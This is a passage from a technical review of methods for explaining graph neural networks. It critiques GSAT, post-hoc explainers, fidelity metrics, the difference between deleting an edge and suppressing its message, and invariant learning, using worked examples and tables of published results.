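Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Inductive Subgraphs as Shortcuts* that GNNs pick up recurring subgraphs early in training even when these do not determine the label. Their task was to classify single nodes. On one dataset, a standard GNN's accuracy fell from 99 to 55 per cent as they relabelled nodes to raise the share of edges between different classes from 10 to 50 per cent. Relabelling changes the task, however, and may have made it harder for other reasons. The results also support the point about bases only by analogy, partly because Wang and colleagues cite an early rise in training loss as a sign of a misleading shortcut, whereas learning the base in Spurious-Motif would make the training loss fall.

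Even without a planted shortcut, an extractor with enough parameters and limited data can find edges that happen to distinguish the training graphs but have no relation to the label in general. Miao and colleagues observed something like this on MUTAG with PGExplainer and GraphMask, another post-hoc explainer. Both selected good edges during the first five to ten passes through the data, while their loss was still high. Further training lowered the loss but made the edges substantially worse. Miao and colleagues attribute this to overfitting, although the frozen GNN's unreliable output on masked graphs could also have contributed. In either case, a user without ground-truth edges would not have known from the loss when to stop training.

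### Labels that contain errors

In all the cases so far, the motif carries at least as much information as the base if the motif fits the budget. Label errors can make the base more informative than the motif, but only if the base depends on the recorded label.

Suppose that the recorded label matches the motif in 80 per cent of graphs and takes each of the other two values in 10 per cent. The motif then carries 0.66 bits about the label instead of 1.585. If the base depends on the recorded label, including its errors, with $b = 0.9$, the base still carries 1.02 bits. The objective is now higher for the base than for the motif, even with unlimited data and a perfect optimiser.

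This could happen in a chemical database if a laboratory made chlorinated variants of every molecule that tested positive and recorded the variants as positive without testing them. Chlorine would then correlate more strongly with the recorded results than the nitro group does, whether or not those results were correct.

The result is different if the base depends on the motif, as it does in Spurious-Motif. The base can then predict the label only through its connection with the motif, so it cannot carry more information about the label than the motif does:

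| Information about the recorded label | Base depends on the motif | Base depends on the recorded label |
|---|---|---|
| Motif alone | 0.66 bits | 0.66 bits |
| Base alone | 0.47 bits | 1.02 bits |
| Both | 0.66 bits | 1.21 bits |

When the base depends on the recorded label, a larger budget does not solve the problem. The base adds 0.54 bits of information about the label to what the motif provides, so an extractor with room for both should keep both. If the budget fits only one, the extractor should keep the base.

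Chen, Zhang and colleagues distinguish these two arrangements by calling the causal features *fully informative* if the spurious part adds nothing about the label once those features are known, and *partially informative* if it does. In their equations, the spurious part is a function of the causal part in the first arrangement and of the label in the second. Both equations leave out noise, but the difference matters only when there is noise, because if the causal part determined the label without error, no other part of the graph could add anything.

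According to *Quantifying Distributional Invariance in Causal Subgraph for IRM-Free Graph Generalization* (2025), the extra information in the partially informative case changes with the source of the data. In the example, chlorine would no longer predict positive results in molecules from another laboratory.

To guarantee that their own method works, Chen, Zhang and colleagues assume that the causal part $C$ varies no more within a class than the spurious part $S$ does, or $H(C \mid Y) \le H(S \mid Y)$. With error-free labels and $b = 0.9$, the two sides are 0 and 0.57 bits, so the assumption holds. In the example with errors, they are 0.92 and 0.57 bits, so the assumption fails.

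### How GSAT limits information

Because GSAT limits information instead of size, it does not need to know how many edges the causal subgraph has. Its objective is to maximise

$$I(G_S;Y) - \beta\, I(G_S;G)$$

where $G_S$ is the selected subgraph. Neither quantity is easy to compute, so GSAT replaces them with bounds:

$$I(G_S;Y) \ge \mathbb{E}\left[\log P_\theta(Y \mid G_S)\right] + H(Y)$$

$$I(G_S;G) \le \mathbb{E}\left[\mathrm{KL}\left(P_\phi(G_S \mid G)\ \|\ Q(G_S)\right)\right]$$

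$P_\theta$ is the classifier's prediction, so raising the lower bound on $I(G_S;Y)$ amounts to ordinary training on the labels. $P_\phi$ is the distribution of subgraphs produced by keeping each edge with its own probability $p$, and $Q$ is a reference distribution that uses the same probability $r$ for every edge. The Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL) measures how far apart these two distributions are, and it becomes the penalty described earlier when written out edge by edge. On most datasets, training starts with $r = 0.9$ and lowers it in steps to 0.7.

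The random removal of edges is essential. If GSAT multiplied each message by a fixed weight of 0.7, the classifier could learn to scale the messages back up and would lose nothing. It cannot recover an edge that is missing from a particular draw. Miao and colleagues tested this by switching off the randomness, the penalty or both, with GIN as the underlying network. The edge AUC on Spurious-Motif changed as follows:

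| Version of GSAT | $b = 0.5$ | $b = 0.7$ | $b = 0.9$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.72 |
| No penalty | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| No randomness | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.55 |
| Neither | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.66 |

The complete version did best at every bias, and the penalty without the randomness did worst. In another comparison at $b = 0.5$, the information penalty consistently beat a penalty on the total edge score. GSAT's results often became worse or more variable when $r$ was close to 0, a setting that pushes it towards small subgraphs.

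However, the penalty blocks less information than the objective suggests. When every edge has $p = 0.7$, the part of the penalty that training can change is zero, but the classifier still receives about 70 per cent of the edges. All six edges of a House survive together in only 12 per cent of draws. A long Ladder nearly always loses some edges, but what remains is usually recognisable, so the classifier can use the base without increasing the penalty. Random removal also damages a small motif more than a large base, so raising the probabilities of motif edges improves prediction more. GSAT may therefore rank the motif first even though its classifier relies partly on the base.

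### When the causal subgraph is optimal

Miao and colleagues support GSAT with a theorem. Suppose that every graph contains a subgraph $G_S^*$ such that

$$Y = f(G_S^*) + \epsilon$$

where $f$ is invertible, so that different causal subgraphs give different values, and the noise $\epsilon$ is independent of the graph. Then, for every $\beta$ between 0 and 1, the theorem states that $G_S^*$ maximises the objective.

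The proof rewrites the objective as

$$(1-\beta)\,I(G;Y) - (1-\beta)\,I(G;Y \mid G_S) - \beta\, I(G;G_S \mid Y)$$

The choice of subgraph does not affect the first term. The second measures the information about the label that the subgraph misses, and the third measures the information in the subgraph that is unrelated to the label. Neither can be negative, so a subgraph for which both are zero is optimal. Miao and colleagues argue that $G_S^*$ is such a subgraph.

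The example with label errors breaks the condition that the noise is independent of the graph. The base depends on the recorded label, so it reveals something about the error. If the motif is a House and the base is a Wheel, the label is probably "Crane". The motif therefore lacks 0.54 bits of information about the label that the rest of the graph contains, so the second term is no longer zero.

The theorem also seems to need a stronger condition than the one it states. Label noise prevents the label from determining the motif, even if the noise is independent of the graph. In the example, 0.92 bits of uncertainty about the motif remain once the label is known, so the third term is not zero either. This affects the conclusion as well as the proof. If 20 per cent of the labels are wrong at random and $\beta = 0.5$, the motif scores 0.66 − 0.79 = −0.13, while an empty subgraph scores 0. The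 theorem holds if the labels contain no errors.

Invertibility is also a restrictive assumption. If either of two unrelated groups of atoms can make a molecule mutagenic, the label is not enough to determine which group is present, so the proof no longer applies.

Other researchers agree that the guarantee is limited. According to *Empowering Graph Invariance Learning with Deep Spurious Infomax* (2024), GSAT and related methods mainly address the fully informative case. Chen, Bian and colleagues say that methods based on limiting information cannot handle the partially informative case, and they tested GSAT on it. They drew one of three labels for each graph and then chose two pieces, each of which matched the label with a set probability. The statistics are the same as in the example with label errors. The table shows accuracy in per cent on test graphs from a different distribution:

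| Causal piece matches label | Other piece matches label | Ordinary GNN | Extractor without a limit | GSAT | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 87% | 73% | 77.3 | 83.8 | 80.5 | 84.7 |
| 87% | 80% | 75.7 | 83.1 | 78.1 | 85.4 |
| 87% | 93% | 51.4 | 53.4 | 48.6 | 84.3 |
| 80% | 93% | 42.7 | 38.3 | 36.6 | 78.4 |

The oracle is their reference for the best achievable result. Its scores are just below the rate at which the causal piece matches the label, as expected of a classifier that uses only that piece.

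GSAT did well while the causal piece was the better predictor, but its accuracy fell to 49 per cent once the spurious piece became the better predictor. In the last row, it was close to the 33 per cent expected from guessing. This pattern is consistent with the information calculation. GSAT also scored below the extractor without an information limit in every row, although the difference in the last row was small compared with the variation between runs. Limiting information did not protect against the stronger spurious piece. Chen, Bian and colleagues used this comparison to promote their own method. They also report accuracy rather than edge AUC, so the table does not directly show which edges GSAT selected.

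### What the Spurious-Motif scores reveal about the cause

In Spurious-Motif the labels contain no errors and each class has its own motif, so the theorem's conditions hold if only the types of the pieces matter. A perfect optimiser of the exact objective would find the motif at all three biases. The edge AUCs that Cai and colleagues list are far from perfect:

| Method | $b = 0.5$ | $b = 0.7$ | $b = 0.9$ |
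|---|---|---|---|
| GNNExplainer | 0.626 | 0.623 | 0.589 |
| PGExplainer | 0.695 | 0.723 | 0.723 |
| GSAT with GIN | 0.785 | 0.741 | 0.720 |

These figures are identical to those Miao and colleagues published in 2022, so they are not an independent replication.

If the correlation between base and label were the main cause of the errors, the scores should be high at $b = 0.5$ and fall steeply as $b$ rises. GSAT's score falls by 0.065, and the decline is probably real given the variation over ten runs. But most of its shortfall from a perfect score is already present at $b = 0.5$, when the base carries only 0.085 bits. GNNExplainer's score falls by less than 0.04, and PGExplainer's rises slightly, by an amount that chance could explain.

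The table has no column for $b = 1/3$, where the base carries no information about the label. If a method scored 0.8 there too, its errors at $b = 0.5$ would have little to do with the correlation.

Edge AUC may also understate the effect because it averages over the whole ranking. Using a different underlying network, Miao and colleagues compared methods by the share of the five highest-scoring edges that belonged to the motif. GNNExplainer's share fell from 20 per cent at $b = 0.5$ to 7 per cent at $b = 0.9$, a much steeper decline than in its edge AUC, while GSAT's fell from 52 to 42 per cent.

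For the two post-hoc explainers, the information calculation concerns the frozen GNN's prediction. If the GNN uses only the base, the base determines its prediction, and the motif carries 1.02 bits about it at $b = 0.9$. Miao and colleagues trained a new GNN for each run before explaining it, and GIN's low accuracy suggests that some of the low scores may be due to the GNN rather than the explainer.

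Changing GSAT without changing its objective affects edge AUC more than the bias does. At $b = 0.9$, edge AUC rose from 0.72 to 0.84 when Miao and colleagues started GSAT from a trained GIN instead of from random parameters, and to 0.89 when they used PNA instead of GIN. The data and the loss formula were the same in all three cases, so the differences must come from the network and the course of its training.

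With PNA, edge AUC even *increased* with the bias, while accuracy on the test graphs fell:

| GSAT with PNA | $b = 0.5$ | $b = 0.7$ | $b = 0.9$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edge AUC | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.89 |
| Accuracy | 68.7% | 64.4% | 57.0% |

The bias would not reduce the accuracy of a classifier that used only the motif. These results are consistent with a classifier that relied increasingly on the base while the extractor still ranked motif edges first. GSAT's penalty allows this, but the scores alone are not enough to confirm that it happened.

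GSAT's decline at higher biases may be partly due to tuning, because Miao and colleagues chose the settings for all three datasets at $b = 0.5$. They also tuned GNNExplainer using ground-truth edges, which a user would not normally have, and it still scored lowest in Cai and colleagues' comparison with PGExplainer and GSAT.

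## When removing edges produces graphs the model has never seen

A post-hoc explainer relies on a frozen GNN's predictions for masked graphs, most of which are very different from the graphs the GNN was trained on. Molecules in MUTAG have about 31 bonds on average. *Towards Robust Fidelity for Evaluating Explainability of Graph Neural Networks* gives the nitro group, which has two bonds, as an example of an explanation.

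The GNN's output for such a fragment can lead an explainer to include edges that the GNN does not use or to miss edges that it does. The toy GNN with a bonus for missing carbon–carbon bonds gave a probability of 0.99 to a bond that it does not use. *GInX-Eval* (Amara, El-Assady and Ying, 2023) reports the opposite error in a GNN trained on MUTAG. When given only the toxic fragment of a toxic molecule, the GNN predicted "non-toxic", and its internal representation moved closer to those of non-toxic molecules.

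### Matching the internal representation

Zhao and colleagues describe the problem with a causal diagram that contains two paths between the graph $G$ and the prediction $\hat{Y}$:

$$G \to C \to \hat{Y}, \qquad G \leftarrow S \to \hat{Y}$$

The left path runs through the features $C$ that the GNN extracts, and the right path through the background factors $S$. Checking only that $\hat{Y}$ stays the same does not distinguish a good explanation from the two failures described earlier: different features that lead to the same class, or an unreliable output on an unfamiliar graph.

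The GNN's internal vectors contain more information than its output. Both kinds of failure should be detectable in these vectors, because different features produce different vectors and an unfamiliar graph produces a vector far from those of the training graphs. Zhao and colleagues therefore also require the subgraph's internal vectors to resemble those of the full graph.

In the toy GNN, the representation could consist of the sum of the oxygen messages and a second number that is 1 if carbon–carbon bonds are missing and 0 otherwise. The full molecule is then represented as (2, 0). The C3–N bond alone gives (0, 1), which is at a squared distance of 5 from the full molecule, although the two predictions are almost equal. The two N–O bonds together with C1–C2 give (2, 0), the same as the full molecule. The carbon–carbon bond belongs in this explanation because, without it, the bonus would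 apply.

The simpler version of the alignment loss adds up such squared distances over all layers and nodes. However, plain distance treats every dimension of the vectors as equally important. The main version therefore measures position relative to other graphs. It computes the vectors of many graphs from the same dataset, groups them into about 20 clusters and takes the cluster centres $a_1, \dots, a_K$ as anchors. For a vector $h$, the list of distances to the anchors is

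$$s = \left(\|h - a_1\|,\ \dots,\ \|h - a_K\|\right)$$

and the loss compares this list for the full graph, $s$, with the list for the subgraph, $\hat{s}$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{align}} = \sum_{l}\sum_{v} \|s_v^{l} - \hat{s}_v^{l}\|^2$$

where $l$ runs over the layers and $v$ over the nodes (or over the whole-graph vector after the readout). The explainer minimises its usual prediction loss plus $\lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{align}}$, under the usual budget. The method needs no retraining of the GNN and works with both GNNExplainer and PGExplainer. A journal version, *Faithful and Consistent Graph Neural Network Explanations with Rationale Alignment* (2023), adds variants that model the clusters as a mixture of Gaussians or estimate mutual information with a neural network.

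The theoretical argument for the extra term is weaker than it looks. Zhao and colleagues propose to maximise the information that the graph, the subgraph and the prediction all share, arguing that the old objective also counts information that the subgraph shares with the prediction but not with the graph. An ordinary GNN computes its prediction from the graph alone, so no such information exists and the two objectives are equal. The term $I(G';G)$, which rewards alignment between the subgraph $G'$ and the full graph, remains in their derivation only because they drop two entropy terms that would cancel it exactly. They consider those terms closely related to the budget.

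Alignment also rewards information about the full graph, which GSAT penalises. With too much weight on alignment, an explainer should favour edges that help reproduce the whole representation, whether or not those edges are relevant. In the experiments, raising $\lambda$ first improved the explanations and then made them worse.

The case for alignment therefore rests on the experiments. Zhao and colleagues trained a three-layer GCN, a common GNN that scales each message according to the number of neighbours of the two nodes, and compared explanations with and without anchors. The table shows the average edge AUC over five runs:

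| Method | BA-Shapes | Tree-Grid | Infection | MUTAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GNNExplainer | 0.931 | 0.862 | 0.922 | 0.749 |
| GNNExplainer with alignment | 0.971 | 0.924 | 0.931 | 0.789 |
| PGExplainer | 0.969 | 0.927 | 0.896 | 0.837 |
| PGExplainer with alignment | 0.987 | 0.947 | 0.916 | 0.945 |

The first three datasets are for node classification. Alignment helped in every case, most of all for PGExplainer on MUTAG. But edge AUC measures how well the explanations match the task, not how well they reflect what the GNN does.

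### A test with a biased GNN

Another experiment by Zhao and colleagues comes closer to testing whether the explanations describe the GNN. They built MixMotif, a dataset similar to Spurious-Motif. Its mix ratio controls how strongly the base correlates with the motif. They trained one GNN on unbiased graphs and another on graphs with a mix ratio of 0.7, then explained both using PGExplainer with the settings they had tuned on the unbiased GNN.

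| | GNN trained without bias | GNN trained with bias |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on unbiased test graphs | 98.2% | 76.5% |
| Accuracy on biased test graphs | 97.8% | 99.4% |
| Motif edge AUC, PGExplainer | 0.711 | 0.748 |
| Motif edge AUC, PGExplainer with alignment | 0.795 | 0.266 |

The biased GNN loses 23 points when the base stops being informative, so it relies on the base to some extent. An explainer that captures this reliance should rank the motif lower than it does for the unbiased GNN, but PGExplainer ranked it slightly higher. With alignment, the motif's edge AUC fell from 0.795 to 0.266, so base edges usually ranked above motif edges and an auditor would have noticed the shortcut.

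It is less clear whether 0.266 is the right value. The biased GNN was 76.5 per cent accurate on unbiased graphs. If it recognised the motif in some of these graphs and relied on the base in the rest, where it would be right a third of the time, then it recognised the motif in about 65 per cent of them. An explanation that places the motif so far below the base may therefore exaggerate the bias. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the correct explanation of the biased GNN is unknown.

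### Making the query more familiar

Alignment leaves masked graphs unchanged and rejects those that the GNN processes differently from the original graph. Other methods change the graph that the GNN receives. MixupExplainer (2023) joins the candidate subgraph to the unselected part of another graph to give the result a more ordinary size and structure. But the borrowed part can also affect the prediction. In Spurious-Motif, it might be a Ladder that the GNN uses to predict a House. D4Explainer generates more natural subgraphs, and ProxyExplainer generates graphs closer to the original distribution.

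Luo, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *NICE*, argue that masking distorts the prediction even when the mask is correct. They masked graphs according to the ground-truth explanations, and the representations still moved away from those of the original graphs. Their explanation is that masking weakens messages as well as removing information. If edge $e$ carries a share $\eta_e$ of the total squared size of the messages in a layer, and $\rho_e$ is its mask value, then

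$$\frac{\text{message size after masking}}{\text{message size before masking}} \le 1 - \sum_e (1-\rho_e^2)\,\eta_e$$

If all messages in a 31-bond molecule are equal, keeping two bonds and masking the rest reduces the average squared message to about 6 per cent of its original value. Weaker messages in one layer also weaken those in the next, so the effect can accumulate with depth.

NICE replaces part of each message with noise of the same size. If $m$ is the original message and $\epsilon$ a random vector of equal length, the GNN receives

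$$\sqrt{\rho}\,m + \sqrt{1-\rho}\,\epsilon$$

At $\rho = 1$ the message is intact, and at $\rho = 0$ it is pure noise. Its average squared size is the same at every $\rho$. In the toy GNN, where an oxygen sends the message 1, the noise is +1 or −1 with equal probability. At $\rho = 0.5$, the bond carries either 1.41 or 0, and the average of the squares is 1. Masking with a weight of 0.5 would always give 0.5, whose square is 0.25.

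The explainer learns one value of $\rho$ for each edge, optimized to preserve the predicted class across 16 random draws of the noise while keeping the sum of the values small. It then scores each edge by how much the edge contributed to restoring the prediction as the values rose from 0 to their learned levels. On eight molecular datasets, with GIN as the GNN throughout, NICE had a higher edge AUC than every competing explainer, beating the runner-up by 0.015 to 0.134.

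The comparison between noise and masking is harder to interpret. Luo, Yin and colleagues measured how much each reduced the GNN's support for its original prediction. They kept either the ground-truth edges or equally many random edges:

| Dataset | Method | Ground-truth edges kept | Random edges kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rings-Count | masking | 0.57 | 0.59 |
| Rings-Count | noise | 0.02 | 0.04 |
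| Rings-Max | masking | 0.36 | 0.48 |
| Rings-Max | noise | 0.14 | 0.13 |

They present the low values for noise as an advantage because the GNN stays close to its normal operation. But on Rings-Max, noise did about the same damage whether the right or the wrong edges remained intact, and on Rings-Count it did almost none either way. Such a perturbation gives an explainer little evidence about which edges matter. The good edge AUCs suggest that training can still extract a signal, perhaps because it adjusts all the edges together over many draws. Noise is also unfamiliar to the GNN, since no oxygen ever sends −1 in the toy example.

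### Retraining the GNN on the reduced graphs

The standard fidelity scores, Fidelity+ and Fidelity−, rely on the same kind of model query as the explainer, so they can be wrong in the same way. Amara and colleagues tested this with two deliberately uninformative baselines: random edge scores and inverted ground truth, which ranks the correct edges last. On BA-2Motifs, the random baseline had the best fidelity of all the methods they compared. On MNISTbin, a dataset of graphs made from digit images, inverted ground truth had the best fidelity by a wide margin.

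Their alternative is to let the GNN adapt. GInX-Eval collects an explainer's scores for all graphs and deletes the top fraction $t$ of the edges from both the training and the test set. It then continues training the GNN on the reduced training graphs and measures

$$\text{GInX}(t) = 1 - \text{accuracy on the reduced test graphs}$$

The procedure repeats this for each value of $t$ from 0.1 upwards. If accuracy falls even after the GNN has had extra training, the deleted edges probably contained information that the remaining graph lacks. On BA-HouseGrid, where each graph contains either houses or grids, deleting the ground-truth edges made accuracy fall sharply once 10 per cent of all edges were gone, but deleting edges in the inverted order did not. Without the extra training, accuracy fell in both cases.

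The ranking of explainers changed considerably under GInX-Eval. Gradient-based methods score an edge by how strongly the output responds to small changes in it, while Occlusion removes parts of the input and records the effect. Under ordinary fidelity, both had done better than GNNExplainer on most datasets. Under GInX-Eval, with about as many edges deleted as the ground truth contains, both scored lowest on every dataset except Benzene. GNNExplainer and GSAT did about as well as the ground truth, but random deletion did too.

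On every dataset except Benzene, deleting random edges hurt accuracy about as much as deleting the ground-truth edges, which limits what the ranking can show. Amara and colleagues suggest that informative edges are strongly correlated, so removing a few of them at random is enough to cause most of the loss in accuracy. On MUTAG, the GNN still reached 85 per cent accuracy after half of the edges were removed at random. Amara and colleagues also assess PGExplainer inconsistently. They list it in one passage among the methods that are no better than random deletion, but write in another that it performs well on GInX and orders the important edges badly.

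A deeper problem is that the retrained GNN is not the one the explainer explained. Suppose a GNN trained on Spurious-Motif at $b = 0.9$ relies entirely on the base, and an explainer correctly highlights the base. After GInX-Eval deletes all the bases, the retrained GNN can learn to recognise the motifs and may reach 100 per cent accuracy, for a GInX score of 0. If another explainer wrongly highlights the motifs, deleting them leaves the bases, which predict the label correctly in 90 per cent of equally biased test graphs. This gives a score of 0.1, so the explainer that is wrong about the original GNN scores higher. GInX-Eval measures which edges are needed to predict the label, so it is more useful for detecting edges that are irrelevant to the task than for checking what a particular GNN does.

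Retraining can also hide a loss of information if the GNN can reconstruct the deleted edges. When Amara and colleagues set the weights of deleted edges to zero but left the graph's structure in place, accuracy changed by around 0.01, compared with around 0.1 when they removed the edges. They conclude that the GNN still learned from the masked edges. The computation that retraining requires is another reason they recommend GInX-Eval for validating other measures and not for routine use.

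*On Discprecncies between Perturbation Evaluations of Graph Neural Network Attributions* (2024) reaches a similar conclusion after applying a reformulated retraining test to four explanation methods on five datasets. Because the results depended on the dataset and the network, the paper rejects retraining as a general benchmark and recommends the test only for a specific combination of network, dataset and explanation size.

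### Removing a few edges at a time

*Towards Robust Fidelity for Evaluating Explainability of Graph Neural Networks* keeps the original GNN and makes the changes to the graph smaller. Let $S$ be the explanation and $R$ the remaining edges, and let $E_\alpha$ select each edge at random with probability $\alpha$. The two robust scores are

$$\text{Fid}_{\alpha_1,+} = \mathbb{E}\left[P(Y \mid G) - P(Y \mid G - E_{\alpha_1}(S))\right]$$

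$$\text{Fid}_{\alpha_2,-} = \mathbb{E}\left[P(Y \mid G) - P(Y \mid S + E_{\alpha_2}(R))\right]$$

Setting $\alpha_1 = 1$ and $\alpha_2 = 0$ gives the ordinary Fidelity+ and Fidelity−. The experiments used $\alpha_1 = 0.1$ and $\alpha_2 = 0.9$, so each query removed about a tenth of the edges in the explanation or about a tenth of the edges outside it.

The toy GNN with the bonus shows why this helps. If the explanation is the C3–N bond alone, ordinary Fidelity− is 0.95 − 0.99 = −0.04. Lower is better, so the bond looks like an excellent explanation. The robust version keeps C3–N and removes each of the other four bonds with probability 0.1. Both carbon–carbon bonds disappear in only 1 per cent of draws, so the bonus rarely applies, but at least one N–O bond disappears in 19 per cent. The average probability is 0.82, so the score is 0.95 − 0.82 = 0.13. The robust score for the two N–O bonds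 is almost 0, as it should be.

To test the scores on trained GNNs, Zheng, Shirani and colleagues damaged ground-truth explanations by controlled amounts. They removed up to 90 per cent of the correct edges and added up to 90 per cent of the others, then calculated how well each score tracked the distance from the ground truth. For Fidelity+, a rank correlation of −1 is ideal because the score should fall as the explanation gets worse:

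| GNN and dataset | Ordinary Fidelity+ | Robust Fidelity+ |
|---|---|---|
| GCN, Tree-Cycles | 0.23 | −0.99 |
| GCN, Tree-Grid | 0.10 | −1.00 |
| GCN, BA-2Motifs | −0.92 | −1.00 |
| GCN, MUTAG | −0.19 | −1.00 |
| GIN, Tree-Cycles | 0.20 | −1.00 |
| GIN, Tree-Grid | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| GIN, BA-2Motifs | −0.84 | −1.00 |
| GIN, MUTAG | −1.00 | −1.00 |

The improvement is large in most rows, but for GIN on Tree-Grid both versions ranked the explanations in exactly the wrong order. According to the paper, this may be because GIN generalises poorly on this node-classification task. If so, the model may not use the ground-truth edges at all, and comparing explanations with them would not be a fair test of the score.

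The experiment ranks damaged copies of the correct explanation, so it does not show how the ranking of explainers such as GNNExplainer and PGExplainer would change. The robust scores also tend to miss edges that can substitute for each other. If either of two bonds is enough for the prediction, the prediction changes only when both are missing, which happens in 1 per cent of draws at $\alpha_1 = 0.1$. *F-Fidelity* (2024), a follow-up by several of the same researchers, adds fine-tuning to the evaluation.

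### Deleting an edge or silencing its message

"Removing an edge" can mean two things, though all these scores are defined as if it meant one. *What Does It Mean to Remove an Edge?* (Di Mauro, Grassia and Mangioni, 2026) distinguishes structural deletion from message suppression. Structural deletion takes the edge out of the graph, so the GNN recalculates everything that depends on the graph's structure, such as each node's number of neighbours. Message suppression leaves the edge in place but sets its message to zero.

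Suppose a GNN weights each message by one over the number of neighbours, and a node has three neighbours $a$, $b$ and $c$. Each message then has a weight of 1/3. Structural deletion of the edges from $a$ and $b$ leaves $c$ as the only neighbour, so its message has a weight of 1. If message suppression is used instead, the node still has three neighbours, and the weight of the message from $c$ remains 1/3.

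With messages of 3, 6 and 9 from $a$, $b$ and $c$, the node originally receives 1 + 2 + 3 = 6. Structurally deleting the edges from $a$ and $b$ raises this to 9, while suppressing their messages lowers it to 3. The results differ because the remaining message, from $c$, contributes 9 after deletion but only 3 after suppression. If the prediction increases with the total the node receives, the two edges count against the prediction under deletion and in favour of it under suppression.

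Di Mauro and colleagues prove that the interventions give identical outputs if every layer meets two conditions. First, adding a message of zero must not change the combined message. Second, the weights of the remaining messages must not depend on which other edges exist. GIN meets both conditions because it adds up the messages. GCN fails the second because its weights depend on the number of neighbours. GATv2, a graph attention network, also fails the second because the attention weights at each node must add up to 1. A GNN that averages messages without separate weights fails the first because a message of zero still counts in the average.

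Learning the scores also requires choosing an intervention. The formula for GNNExplainer masks the adjacency matrix, but the version in PyTorch Geometric, a widely used software library, multiplies the messages by the mask after the GNN has calculated their weights. A researcher who learns scores with this version and then evaluates them by deleting edges is using two different interventions.

To measure the consequences, Di Mauro and colleagues built two edge rankings for each GNN, one with each intervention, and scored both rankings under both interventions. The rankings came from Integrated Gradients, a method that raises all edge weights from 0 to 1 and adds up each edge's effect on the output along the way. For each ranking, they removed the top 10 to 50 per cent of the edges in steps and calculated the area under the curve of the resulting drop in the predicted class's logit (its score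 before conversion to a probability). If $F_{SM}$ is the area for the ranking built by structural deletion and scored by message suppression, and the other areas follow the same pattern, the comparison uses

$$C_S = F_{SS} - F_{MS}, \qquad C_M = F_{MM} - F_{SM}, \qquad D = C_S + C_M$$

$C_S$ is the advantage of the structural ranking under structural deletion, and $C_M$ is the advantage of the message-based ranking under message suppression. $D$ would be zero if the choice of scoring intervention did not affect how the two rankings compare.

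The experiment covered nine graph-classification datasets, with 40 trained models for each combination of dataset and type of GNN. For GIN, the two interventions agreed to within 0.00001 on the logit, as the proof predicts. For GCN and GATv2, there were 11 usable combinations, and $D$ was clearly positive in 10 of them. Five of the 11 show the range of outcomes:

| Dataset and GNN | $C_S$ | $C_M$ | $D$ |
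|---|---|---|---|
| BA-MultiShapes, GCN | 1.49 | 1.63 | 3.12 |
| Mutagenicity, GCN | 0.89 | 0.22 | 1.11 |
| Mutagenicity, GATv2 | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0.28 |
| Synth-Dist, GCN | −0.11 | 1.24 | 1.13 |
| BA-2Motifs, GCN | −0.55 | 0.29 | −0.26 |

In nine of the 11 combinations, both $C_S$ and $C_M$ were positive, so under each intervention, the ranking built with the help of that intervention scored better than the other. On Synth-Dist, by contrast, the message-based ranking had the larger area under both interventions, but its lead was much smaller under structural deletion. For BA-2Motifs, the 95 per cent interval for $D$ included zero. The result there also depended on treating the two directions of an edge separately. When Di Mauro and colleagues removed both directions together, $D$ was positive in all 11 combinations.

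The pattern was weaker for GNNExplainer. A fixed ranking from the PyTorch Geometric version scored differently under the two interventions in seven of the 11 combinations, but not always in the same direction. Di Mauro and colleagues also compared two GNNExplainer masks, one built with each intervention. Each mask had the larger area under its own intervention in only four combinations. They call this part exploratory because repeated runs of GNNExplainer often produced different rankings.

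These results weaken published comparisons of explainers on GCN and GATv2 that do not specify how they removed edges, because a small lead in fidelity may reflect that the explainer and the evaluator removed edges in the same way. Di Mauro and colleagues consider neither method correct in general. Structural deletion is suitable for testing what the GNN would predict if a bond did not exist, but it can create chemically implausible molecules. Message suppression keeps the molecule intact and is suited to measuring how much a bond's message contributes to the prediction, though it can produce internal computations that never occurred in training.

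Di Mauro and colleagues also warn that a large drop in the output does not by itself establish "a causal effect in the data-generating process". Removing a Ladder that the GNN relies on can cause such a drop under either intervention, even though the Ladder's edges are spurious for the task. Better queries to the same frozen GNN cannot show that the edges are spurious, because the evidence is in how the relation between the base and the label changes across data sources.

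## Keeping only the edges that predict in every environment

Suppose that two laboratories each contribute half of a Spurious-Motif training set, one with a bias of $b = 0.9$ and the other with $b = 0.5$. A graph that contains a Ladder then has the label "House" with probability 0.9 in the first laboratory's data and 0.5 in the second's. A graph that contains a House has that label in both. Researchers call each source of data an environment, and they call a relation invariant if it is the same in every environment. For any two environments $e_1$ and $e_2$, the causal part $C$ of a graph satisfies

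$$P^{e_1}(Y \mid C) = P^{e_2}(Y \mid C)$$

whereas the corresponding probabilities for the rest of the graph, $S$, may differ. Invariant learning trains an extractor to keep the edges whose relation to the label is stable and to drop the others. Because invariance is a property of the data, the method addresses edges that are spurious for the task. It does not test whether a classifier uses the edges that the extractor shows.

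### What pooled data leave open

If the laboratory of every graph is recorded, one can compare the two sets of probabilities directly. This works only if the spurious relation changes between laboratories, a condition that Chen, Bian and colleagues call variation sufficiency. If $b = 0.9$ in both laboratories, the Ladder would pass the comparison too.

Without the record, the two pieces can be impossible to tell apart, as in the earlier example where both disagreed with the label in 20 per cent of the pooled graphs. Chen, Bian and colleagues therefore add a second condition, variation consistency, which requires that the same piece be the better predictor in every environment. However, their formula requires only that $H(C \mid Y) \neq H(S \mid Y)$ in each environment. The earlier example should be excluded, but it satisfies the formula because the two pieces disagreed with the label at different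 rates within each laboratory.

The stricter version in words does not solve the problem either, because the pieces need not be tied. Consider two possible worlds in which a nitro group and chlorine each predict a binary label with some errors:

| | Nitro group disagrees with label | Chlorine disagrees with label |
|---|---|---|
| World where the nitro group is causal | 20% in both laboratories | 25% in one, 35% in the other |
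| World where chlorine is causal | 15% in one, 25% in the other | 30% in both laboratories |
| Pooled data in either world | 20% | 30% |

In both worlds, the nitro group is the better predictor in each laboratory and the spurious relation changes between laboratories, so both conditions hold. But the pooled data have the same distribution in both worlds, so an algorithm given only these data must select the same piece in both and will be wrong in one.

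Choosing between the pieces requires something from outside the pooled data. This could be a record of which laboratory each graph came from, a set of graphs in which the correlation is absent, an expert's judgement about individual graphs, or an assumption about which piece predicts the label better.

### How DIR makes its own environments

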